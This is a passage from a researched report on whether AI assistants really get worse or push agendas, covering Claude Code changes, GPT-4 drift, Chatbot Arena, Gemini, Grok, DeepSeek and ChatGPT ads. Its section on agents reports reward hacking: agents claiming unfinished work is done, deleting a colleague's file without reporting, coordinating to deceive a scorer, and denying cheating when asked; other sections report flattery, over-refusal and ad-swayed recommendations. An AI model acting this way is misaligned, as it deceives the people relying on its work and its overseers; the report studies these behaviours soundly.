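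Anthropic was short of computing power. It told Nolan that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours, and it had introduced usage caps for those hours. It denied to Axios that the lower effort setting was related to the shortage. When the model reasons for longer, Anthropic earns more from customers who pay by the amount of text, but subscribers on a flat fee only cost it more. The three changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the interface that developers pay for by use. That pattern fits the cost theory, but it would also fit a product team changing its own product for some other reason.

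The strongest accusation came from a Hacker News commenter who claimed to have written the AMD report. They alleged that Anthropic varied the amount of reasoning with server load, hid the reasoning to conceal this, and gave subscribers about a tenth of the former depth. Cherny had said that hiding the reasoning did not affect the reasoning itself, and the postmortem describes no adjustment for load. Outsiders could test the allegation by running identical tasks at busy and quiet hours, through both a subscription and the paid interface, with enough repetitions to rule out chance. Another commenter offered a poor result from 3 a.m. UTC as evidence against the load theory, but that is 8 p.m. in California and may not have been a quiet hour.

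Some complaints remain unexplained. Laurenzo's team noticed the decline in February, but the earliest of the three changes took effect on 4 March. Either the February figures reflect the hidden reasoning, as Cherny suggested, or something else had also made Claude worse. The other change he named, which let the model decide how long to reason, fits the timing, but the postmortem does not list it as a cause. InfoQ also reports complaints on Reddit that Claude Code passed work to the cheaper Haiku model more often than expected, which users could see only in detailed logs. This is closer to hidden cost-cutting than anything in the postmortem, although delegating simple steps to a small model is also a sensible design.

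Anthropic's early responses made people more suspicious. Nolan writes that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and that some users said they felt "gaslit" and had cancelled their subscriptions. When the true explanation came after six weeks, many people took it as another excuse. The analyst Patrick Moorhead asked Claude, which replied that talk of secret nerfing "overstates what happened". But Claude had no access to Anthropic's decisions, just as Grok had no access to the reasons for its suspension. Some users may also have simply come to expect more.

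### Agents that cut corners

Laurenzo accused Claude of reporting unfinished work as done. Researchers have found the same problem in many agents, which are assistants that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Developers train agents partly by trial and error, rewarding attempts that pass an automatic check. If a shortcut passes the check, training makes the agent more likely to use it. Satisfying whatever measures the work without properly doing the work is known as reward hacking.

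In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents from 20 models cheated in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

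| Model | Company | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, since the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The rates also come from Gray Swan's scenarios, and everyday work may offer more or fewer chances to cheat. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. Even so, the gap between 1% and 60% is far too large to be chance, and models from the same developer can differ widely. A user who says her agent cuts corners may be right about her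 model, even if a colleague using a different model doesn't see this behavior.

Asking the agent whether it really finished is not reliable, so the user has to look at the work itself, for example by running the program or counting the transcribed pages. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit it when asked. The institute's own account, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations.

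"Lazy" is still a poor description, because an agent may put more work into avoiding a task than doing it properly would take. In July 2026, according to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

Users more often report the opposite fault, an agent that does too much. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, which an AI classifier sorted into overlapping categories. It labelled 43% of them as overeagerness and 6% as reward hacking, in which the agent games the check on its work. Nobody has verified the individual reports, and people may be more likely to post about an agent that deleted their files than about one that stopped early.

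## Whether assistants get worse or users become harder to please

A user who says her assistant has got worse is comparing its answers with what she expects, so she would make the same complaint whether the answers had got worse or her expectations had risen. She may also be asking harder questions than she did a few months ago, because she has learned what the assistant can do. When complaints increase on a forum, the people posting may not be the ones who were happy before.

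In July 2023, OpenAI executive Peter Welinder denied that the company had made GPT-4 dumber. His "current hypothesis", in a tweet reproduced by Digital Trends (2023), was that heavier use makes people notice problems they had missed. Willison (2023) also thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and people were seeing more of the flaws. Both men were describing habituation, in which people get used to something and it stops impressing them. This explanation suited OpenAI, and neither man offered data for it.

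### What changed in GPT-4 in 2023

Evidence that GPT-4 had changed appeared six days after Welinder's tweet. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered to developers. They asked each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told it to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

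All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tried the same versions on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June one nearly always guessed "composite". Even when the March version wrote out its steps, it listed the possible factors without dividing by them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the update had changed the model's default guess, and that the test did not show a loss of ability.

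In October 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou revised their paper, using 500 primes and 500 composites. On this set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version. The June version called almost every number composite, which is enough to get half of a balanced set right, so the criticism holds for June. It fits March less well, because always guessing "prime" would have scored only about 50%. If the March version still recognised about 98% of the primes, it must have got about 70% of the composites right. That may not have taken much skill, since about two-thirds of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, the range of the original primes, end in an even digit or a 5 and so are easy to recognise. Narayanan and Kapoor had left such numbers out of their own test.

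Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour. A model gets its capabilities from an initial round of training that costs too much to repeat, while companies regularly adjust its behaviour with cheaper training afterwards. In the first prime-number test, the June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and the average reply fell from 821 characters in March to about four. The June version may still have had whatever ability the March version had. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this is little help to a user whose prompts no longer work.

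The other results for GPT-4 do not depend on the choice of numbers:

| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered questions from opinion polls | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Directly answered sensitive questions that it was supposed to decline | 21% | 5% |
| Gave a yes-or-no answer in exactly the format requested | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Left out "sorry" and "as an AI model" when told to | 74% | 19% |
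| Wrote code that passed its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Wrote code that passed once the researchers removed the text around it | 52% | 70% |

A user who complained that summer that GPT-4 declined more questions and ignored instructions would have been right about these versions. GPT-4's code had improved, but the June version had started putting formatting marks around the code that stopped it from running, so a complaint that the model had lost its ability to program would have been wrong.

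A company can also change a product without changing the model's version. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports repeated tests of Grok 4 with a prompt about a piece of pseudo-science. On Grok's website in October 2025, the scores ranged from 10 to 92. Two weeks later they had settled between 70 and 75, although xAI had announced no new version. Through the API, which developers use to connect their software to the model, the average score was 24.8 both times, so tests of the API alone would have missed the change on the website.

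### The same models, judged more harshly

To test habituation, researchers need people to judge an unchanged model over many months without knowing which model it is. Chatbot Arena happened to collect such judgments. Its visitors compare replies from two unnamed models and can vote for one, declare a tie, or say that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. Some of the models were dated versions that their makers describe as fixed, including the June 2023 GPT-4. The rest had published weights.

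In a simple model of each vote, *a* and *b* are the quality of the two answers as the voter sees them, and *r* is the lowest quality she will accept. She votes "both are bad" if max(*a*, *b*) < *r*, so that even the better answer falls short. Otherwise she picks the better one. In this invented example, a voter judges the same six pairs of answers, first with *r* = 50 and later with *r* = 60.

| Request | Model A | Model B | Vote at 50 | Vote at 60 |
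|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday poem | 85 | 70 | A | A |
| Cover letter | 74 | 66 | A | A |
| Spreadsheet formula | 61 | 68 | B | B |
| Recipe | 58 | 45 | A | Both bad |
| Translation | 52 | 47 | A | Both bad |
| Travel plan | 44 | 55 | B | Both bad |

With the lower threshold she rejects nothing, and A wins four votes out of six. With the higher one she rejects half the pairs, and A wins two of the remaining three. The models are as good as before and A is still ahead by the same ratio, but she could honestly say that she is disappointed more often. She would cast the same votes if her threshold had stayed at 50 and she had become better at spotting mistakes, and so rated every answer ten points lower. The Arena data can't distinguish a higher threshold from closer scrutiny, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu count both as becoming pickier.

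Voters became harsher. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. Between those periods, the share rose for all fourteen pairs, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The rankings held steady at the same time. The stronger model won about two-thirds of the votes that picked a winner, and that share showed no trend in 2024. If one company had quietly weakened its model, that model should have started losing to its rivals more often. The stronger model's share did fall in the first months of the data, but the evidence for stable rankings comes mainly from 2024, when people cast 92% of the votes.

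A change in who was voting can't explain the whole rise. Among voters who returned over at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month when each voter was compared only with themselves. Newcomers' first recorded votes were also harsher the later they arrived, by 1.25 points a month, so they probably formed their standards elsewhere. Voters who had just seen a strong model were not harsher in their next verdict, so standards seem to change slowly.

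The answers could also have become less satisfactory for reasons unrelated to the voters. Chen, Zheng and Zhu checked three.

- *Harder questions.* Adjusting for the language, subject and difficulty of the requests reduced the monthly rise only slightly, to 1.63 points. For easy English requests it was 1.30.
- *Hidden changes in how the models ran.* The rise was 1.41 points for pairs of dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions. It was 1.16 for models whose answers stayed the same length, which a new system prompt would often have altered.
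- *Changes to the website.* Looking only at the periods between redesigns, the researchers found rises of between 1.03 and 2.61 points, depending on how many redesigns they counted.

The check on questions is the weakest of these checks, because the data do not include the text of the requests. Voters may have asked for harder things in ways the difficulty labels missed.

Another test makes a hidden decline in particular models unlikely. Of 18 models with many votes, 17 seemed to get worse. For each model, the researchers measured the drift on pairs that did not include it and subtracted that drift from the model's results. The average apparent worsening fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Worse products could explain this only if rival companies' models and freely published ones all declined together.

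Meanwhile the models on offer improved a great deal. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to win about 78% of comparisons with one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet across all votes, people rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

The study has several limits. It tracks voters by network address, so a family or an office may count as one voter, and a person who votes from home and from work may count as two. The data end in August 2024, before most people had used agents, and standards may have risen faster or levelled off since. Arena's voters also differ from the people who complain. They enjoy comparing models, and most of their votes follow a single question and answer, whereas a typical complaint comes from someone who has used one product for months, knows who makes it and may be paying for it. Better models may have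 raised people's standards, but the models on Arena improved almost in a straight line over time, so anything else that grew over the same months could also be the cause.

A rise of less than two points a month also can't explain a sudden wave of complaints about one product. Users of Claude reported a decline within particular weeks in 2025 and 2026, and Anthropic did find faults. Habituation better explains slow disenchantment with a product that nobody can show has changed. It may also make users less forgiving when a real fault occurs.

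### Reddit before and after new releases

Reddit posts are more direct evidence of users' complaints, although the products they discuss keep changing. For *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI, written between October 2022 and December 2025. They used a language model to label posts as positive, neutral or negative towards the AI system mentioned, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of human readers on a sample of 150. Of the labelled posts, 38% were negative and 20% were positive.

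The table shows how each company's shares changed, in percentage points, up to December 2025.

| Company | From | Positive posts | Negative posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | November 2022 | no clear trend | +18.8 |
| Google | March 2023 | no clear trend | +14.6 |
| Anthropic | November 2023 | +12.2 | −14.0 |
| Meta | April 2023 | +12.5 | no clear trend |
| xAI | December 2024 | no clear trend | no clear trend |
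| DeepSeek | December 2024 | no clear trend | no clear trend |

Opinion of OpenAI and Google worsened, but opinion of Anthropic did not, so rising standards alone cannot explain the results. Loyal fans do not seem to account for the difference, since posts about Anthropic's models were more often negative in the Claude forums than elsewhere. A company can apparently stay ahead of its users' expectations if its products improve fast enough. The largest favourable shift around any release came with Claude 4, when Claude Code also became widely available.

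Posts from before and after a release show that users' expectations can jump as well as change gradually. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, complaints about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest increase for any theme in the study. Users were mostly disappointed about voice and video rather than the model's writing, because OpenAI had demonstrated natural voice conversation and live video that most people could not use yet.

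The product itself changed in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model many users were attached to, with GPT-5. The share of negative posts then rose by 10.3 percentage points. Users complained about the forced switch and about writing and coding routines that no longer worked. A new model can do better on tests and still be worse for people whose work relies on the old one.

Claude 4.1, also released in August 2025, was the only Anthropic release after which opinion clearly worsened, with negative posts up 6.4 points. Talk of declining performance grew, coinciding with a bug that Anthropic acknowledged and new weekly usage limits. But some users had already expected a decline. When the model came out, one advised others to save screenshots as proof for when Anthropic quietly made it worse. Users who expect this may take an ordinary bad answer as confirmation.

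Reddit users are more technical than most people, and other events happen in the weeks around a release. Only 17 of the 35 releases coincided with a shift in opinion too large to be explained by chance.

### How to tell which side changed

To tell whether an assistant got worse or its users became harder to please, someone has to keep one side of the comparison fixed. One way is to have the same panel judge both the assistant and a reference model that has not changed. Suppose the panel accepts 80% of the assistant's answers in March and 68% in June, while the share it accepts from the reference model falls from 80% to 75%. If the panel's standards rose equally for both, about five of the assistant's twelve lost percentage points come from the higher standards and seven from a decline in the assistant.

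The reference model has to be fixed, and a familiar name does not guarantee this. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes in models that companies hosted for customers, including 34 in models with published weights, which users might expect to be stable. The host can still change how such a model runs, so a copy on the tester's own computer is safer.

Dated versions help to show whether the model itself changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that all nine AI developers examined offer versioned names through their APIs. An undated name can refer to different models over time, and DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" went through ten releases in nineteen months. A software developer who suspects a decline can send the same requests to the old and new dated versions, as Chen, Zaharia and Zou did, if the old one is still available. Statistical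 tests, such as the one in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), are designed to let an ordinary API customer detect that a model has changed, but they do not show whether it is worse.

A subscriber can't learn from any of this what she is getting in the chat window. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven developers with a comparable chatbot discloses which dated version is running it. Even API customers have to take the company's word for the version, and the version name doesn't reveal changes to the system prompt or filters. Six of the nine developers also have terms of use that restrict outside testing or could discourage it.

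A subscriber can run a rough blind comparison to check whether an assistant has got worse. While she is still satisfied with it, she saves a set of typical requests and their replies, including the mediocre ones, because saving only the best would make later replies look worse. When she suspects a decline, she sends the same requests again, several times each to allow for chance. She then removes the dates, shuffles the old and new replies together, and asks a colleague which ones are better. If the colleague clearly prefers the old replies, the assistant has probably got worse for those requests. If the colleague has no preference, the subscriber's standards may have risen, or the decline may affect a kind of work that she did not save.

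## The belief that the company is pushing a political or commercial agenda

Some users believe that an assistant refuses, hedges or changes the subject because its owner wants them to think, vote or buy in a certain way. They can suspect this even when the assistant works as well as it always has.

As with a suspected shadowban, users may be able to show that the answers lean in some direction, but not that the company intended it. Showing intent usually takes evidence of what people at the company decided, such as an admission, an instruction that has become public or a law the company must obey. Some evidence of this kind exists for well-known cases involving Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek.

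### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024 Google's Gemini app began drawing pictures of people on request. Within weeks, users were sharing historically inaccurate pictures of people of colour, including Black soldiers in Nazi uniform. According to Value the Markets' *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes 'overcompensate' for diversity*, some users accused the tool of an anti-white bias. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described the pictures as "often downplaying or even ignoring White people". On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from drawing people.

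The next day Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a user anywhere in the world who asked for football players would not get only one ethnicity, but the tuning failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Second, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests entirely. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that.

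Users were therefore right that Google had deliberately influenced who appeared in the pictures. The claim that Google was hostile to white people is much weaker. A company with that aim would be unlikely to want pictures of Black Nazis, but a rule to show a variety of people, with no exception for historical scenes, would produce them. Raghavan had a strong incentive to call the results a mistake, and he did not publish the settings behind them, so outsiders cannot fully verify his account.

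Michigan Public (2024) quotes a note to staff in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, conceded that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias" and called this "completely unacceptable". He did not say that anyone had intended those responses, but people who had accused Google of bias could still quote the note as a confession.

In *AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025), the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall describes another example from the same month. A user asked Gemini who had done more harm to society, Elon Musk by tweeting memes or Hitler, and Gemini would not choose. An admirer of Musk could easily take this as a political insult. But one would also expect this reply from a model that has learned to avoid taking sides and does so even when the answer is obvious. Google quickly fixed the reply.

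### Grok and its owner

In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in replies to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics. Grok supplied them, then discussed attacks on white farmers in South Africa. Many people suspected that Musk was responsible. He was born in South Africa and, as SpaceDaily reports, had accused the country's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people".

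xAI's statement supports part of this suspicion. It gave the time of the change, about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, and acknowledged that the new instruction directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The instruction was in the prompt for Grok's replies on X, which is how one edit could affect conversations about any subject at all. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI as stating that the change had "circumvented" its process for reviewing prompts.

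xAI's own account was that somebody meant Grok to deliver a political message. The company did not name the person in its statement, and there is no proof that Musk or anyone else in charge knew about the change. xAI disowned the change, reversed it and promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

Musk has been open about wanting Grok to have a different political tone. According to PolitiFact, he sees it as an alternative to chatbots he considers left-leaning, and programmers under his direction have worked to remove "woke ideology" from its replies. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler, and xAI temporarily took it offline. That week, users of the new Grok 4 noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving an opinion.

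Willison (2025, *Grok*) reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and demanded a one-word answer. According to Grok's displayed reasoning, Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". The Decoder reports similar searches on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but none when a user asked about the best type of mango.

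When Willison asked Grok for its system prompt, the text it gave him contained no instruction to follow its owner, although the obvious inference is that xAI had given it one. The text did include an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. Grok's behaviour also depended on small differences in wording. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of "you", Grok ran several general searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. When another user asked the original question, Grok searched for its own past statements and then answered "Palestine".

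Willison guessed that Grok had information identifying xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so looked up Musk's views when someone asked for its opinion. Four days later xAI gave much the same explanation. It added an instruction to Grok's prompt to rely on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

This explanation is probably right, since a deliberate rule to follow Musk should not have depended on the choice between "you" and "one". It isn't certain, because the prompt is only part of what shapes a model, and outsiders could not inspect the training. Whatever the cause, some answers on public controversies did take the owner's opinions into account, and a user who did not open the reasoning log would not have known.

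### DeepSeek and Chinese politics

When DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, refuses political questions, many users blame state censorship. The rules they suspect are in published regulations that took effect in August 2023. These require generative AI services in China to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release.

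Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, measured how models behave on the topics these rules cover. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics and put them to four Chinese and five American models, generally in 100 separate conversations with each. Most of the questions concerned events or people the government is known to have censored, such as protests and dissidents. The table gives the share of questions in Chinese that each model refused.

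| Model | Year tested | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five American models | 2023 or 2025 | 0% to 2.8% |

Causes other than censorship may contribute to this large gap, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it. If the only cause were that Chinese models learn from Chinese writing that already lacks the forbidden material, refusals should mostly disappear in English. They did fall in English, but by much less than the difference between Chinese and American models. If Chinese companies had less money or different customers, that should affect answers on all subjects, yet the gap was much narrower on 30 less sensitive questions.

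The models' release dates are also consistent with an effect of regulation. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the regulations took effect. But it was also developed at a university, which might explain its low refusal rate just as well. Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational and doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals. They conclude that other explanations can't account for all of the difference, and that censorship may be an important factor.

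Users can also see when a model refuses, but they may not notice when it gives a false answer. DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models that Pan and Xu checked. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Some such errors may come from gaps in the model's knowledge, but whatever the cause, a user who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to suspect anything, like the Facebook users who did not know that posts were missing. Users might also not realize that a refusal was political. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rocks nearby carry an inscription praising Mao.

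CSET cites no test for its claim that DeepSeek's refusals vanish when people run the weights themselves, and the retrained versions of R1 suggest otherwise. Pan and Xu asked their questions through APIs, so the refusals were not confined to the consumer app, but a company can filter its API too. The regulations require companies to prevent illegal content by retraining models as well as by screening. If DeepSeek complied by retraining, at least some of the censorship would be in the weights. Some of the reports may conflict because people ran different models, since DeepSeek also used the R1 name for smaller models it had built on other companies' models. Someone could settle this by running the full published weights on independent machines with no added software, asking the 145 questions, and comparing the refusals with those from DeepSeek's own service.

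Of these cases, DeepSeek's refusals are the most likely to have been deliberate, although the agenda was the Chinese government's and the company may have had little choice. Somebody also intended Grok's remarks about South Africa, perhaps without the company's approval. Gemini's pictures came from a clumsy correction, and probably nobody decided that Grok should search for Musk's opinions.

### Who sees a political slant

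Most suspicions of political bias come from a general feeling that the answers lean one way, not from a particular scandal. In 2025 Hall and fellow political scientists Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer tested how widely Americans share this impression. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to the public in pairs, without naming the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people.

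*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant, but Republicans saw a stronger one and found it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats found it in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. On average, ratings of the models from Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

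An owner's politics were a poor guide to these ratings. Musk's xAI had the second most left-leaning models in the study, and Hall reports that Grok was rated the most left-leaning of all when the researchers repeated the study with newer models in late summer. Whatever Musk wanted, a user who expected Grok to lean right because of him would have been wrong about its answers to these questions.

DeepSeek was rated neutral, but the survey's questions were about American disputes, such as school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty. A model can seem fair on all of these and still refuse a third of questions about China, so a neutral rating in such a survey doesn't show that the model is neutral on other topics.

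The ratings also measure people's perceptions, which may be inaccurate. This matters less here than it would for a question about vaccines, because the facts don't settle most of these questions. For example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolishing the death penalty on the ground that life is always valuable, without mentioning victims' families or whether executions deter crime. People rated this answer as left-leaning, which is understandable whichever side is right about the death penalty.

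None of this shows that the companies wanted a slant. Models from American and Chinese companies, including xAI and Alibaba, seemed to lean the same way, which suggests a shared cause. The models learn from much of the same writing, and the people who rate answers during training may prefer a similar tone. Companies can also learn from one another's products. It seems less likely that companies with such different owners each decided to favour the American left.

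But a company can tolerate a slant it did not plan. The researchers found that instructing a model to be neutral made its answers seem less slanted, particularly to Republicans. A company that knows this and doesn't give the instruction has, in a sense, made a choice. It may have a good reason, because a model that treats every question as evenly balanced will sometimes misstate the evidence, as Gemini's answer about Hitler did. The Trump administration's order that AI be ideologically neutral does not solve this problem.

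Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, report that models often avoid ideological prompts, which complicates earlier claims that they favour one party. A model that avoids such prompts on all sides has no partisan preference in the usual sense. But a user who is refused on a subject she cares about can't tell general caution from hostility to her views unless she also tries the opposite request.

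### The hostile media effect

People who feel strongly about an issue tend to see neutral coverage of it as biased against their side. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. In a 1985 study, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television news reports about the 1982 massacre in Beirut's refugee camps. Each group thought the reports favoured the other. Partisans may compare coverage with what they believe to be true, so a balanced report seems to leave out their side's most important facts and give the other side undeserved space.

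Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that Republicans and Democrats both saw a slant to the left in chatbots, though Democrats saw a smaller one. In the late-summer survey, Democrats saw it in three of the five major models. If the effect fully explained complaints about chatbots, Democrats would have seen a slant to the right. So the impression of a left-leaning slant doesn't come from partisanship alone, though partisanship may well account for some of the difference in how strong the slant seemed.

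The survey was not designed to test the hostile media effect, and hiding the models' names may have weakened the effect, since people can't hold a company's reputation against an unlabelled answer. Real users know whose product they are using. A better test would show partisans on each side answers that neutral readers judge to be balanced, and tell only some of them which company's assistant wrote the answers.

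*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an American experiment in which some participants received information suggesting that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Both Democrats and Republicans became more likely to see it as biased against them, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant. ChatGPT was also less able to persuade people who believed this. Reports of bias can therefore create an impression that the answers alone might not have given. But the experiment changed what people believed beforehand, so it does not show that they would see hostility in a balanced answer without prompting.

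Suspicion among Democrats may take another form. Brookings describes conservatives as worried about chatbots' ideological bias and liberals as objecting to technology executives' closeness to the Trump administration. If they already assume a motive, a liberal user could read a cautious answer about immigration as an attempt to please the government, while a conservative could read the same answer as liberal squeamishness.

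### Advertising in ChatGPT

Some users believe that an assistant's answers serve advertisers, keep people chatting or push them to pay. This became much more plausible in January 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, connects the reversal with internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026.

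OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the free tier and on Go, a cheap subscription. In its announcement, *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026, Romanian edition), OpenAI promises "answer independence", under which ads do not influence answers, carry a label and appear apart from the reply. The system chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to ads. During the test it was not supposed to show them near sensitive subjects such as health or politics. By May the company planned to extend the test to countries including Britain, Brazil and Japan.

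Kitson (2026) reports in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* that the marketing firm SE Ranking ran 50,000 prompts and found ads on 25% to 30% of commercial queries in both ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Users of some other assistants have less reason to suspect a commercial motive. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found no official documentation of paid ads inside the Gemini app, Grok or DeepSeek, and Anthropic had committed to keeping ads out of Claude.

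OpenAI reported in March that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics". This is weak support for its promise, since people can trust an answer that an ad has influenced. The marketing blog *Ads Inside AI Assistants* (KampaignLab, 2026) reports a more relevant finding, that 88% of advertisers do not appear among the sources cited in the answer beside their ad. Buying an ad evidently does not guarantee a citation. But the figure does not compare these answers with answers to the same questions when no ad appears, and an answer can recommend a brand without citing its website.

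Experiments do show that ads can sway a model that reads them. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by physicians, sometimes with a real, clearly labelled drug ad just before the case. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the ad and 47.6% with it. In four cases, the advertised drug was never chosen without the ad and always chosen with it. The drugs to choose from were often all reasonable treatments, so a doctor reading the answer would have seen nothing wrong. When models explained their choice in their own words, they mentioned the ad only 29.9% of the time.

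The researchers put the ad into the text that the model was working from, and did not test ChatGPT's own ads. If OpenAI's system adds ads to the screen after the model has written its reply, and never passes them to the model, they cannot influence it in this way. Outsiders can't inspect that arrangement, but it matters because labelling the ad, which helps readers recognise it, did not stop these models from being swayed.

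A company could also tell its model to favour a sponsor. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle such conflicts of interest. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that, in those tests, most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator's instructions gently encouraged it. These models were following an instruction that ranked above the user's, but the traveller would see only a friendly suggestion. *Just Ask for a Table* also found a defence, which it tested on 12 models. The user adds one sentence asking for a table, which presumably makes it harder for the model to leave out the cheaper flight.

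Some answers sound like sales talk even if nobody has paid for them. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) audited 1,536 responses to questions about products. ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person in 79% of its responses that recommended something, compared with 7% for Gemini. "If I had to buy just one" sounds like a shop assistant, and a user who knows that ChatGPT carries ads may well wonder whether someone paid for the recommendation. But the recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question, which suggests chance more than a standing arrangement with a manufacturer. The audit does not show that ads caused the preferences.

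The suspicion that assistants try to keep people talking has a similar basis. OpenAI sells ads by the view and by the click, so it can earn more from free users who stay longer. According to CSET, changes in training made ChatGPT too ready to flatter and agree with users in April 2025, well before the ads, and OpenAI withdrew the update. This episode is not evidence of a plan to lengthen conversations, because training that rewards replies people like can produce flattery without one. But a company that profits from longer conversations has less reason to look for such faults.

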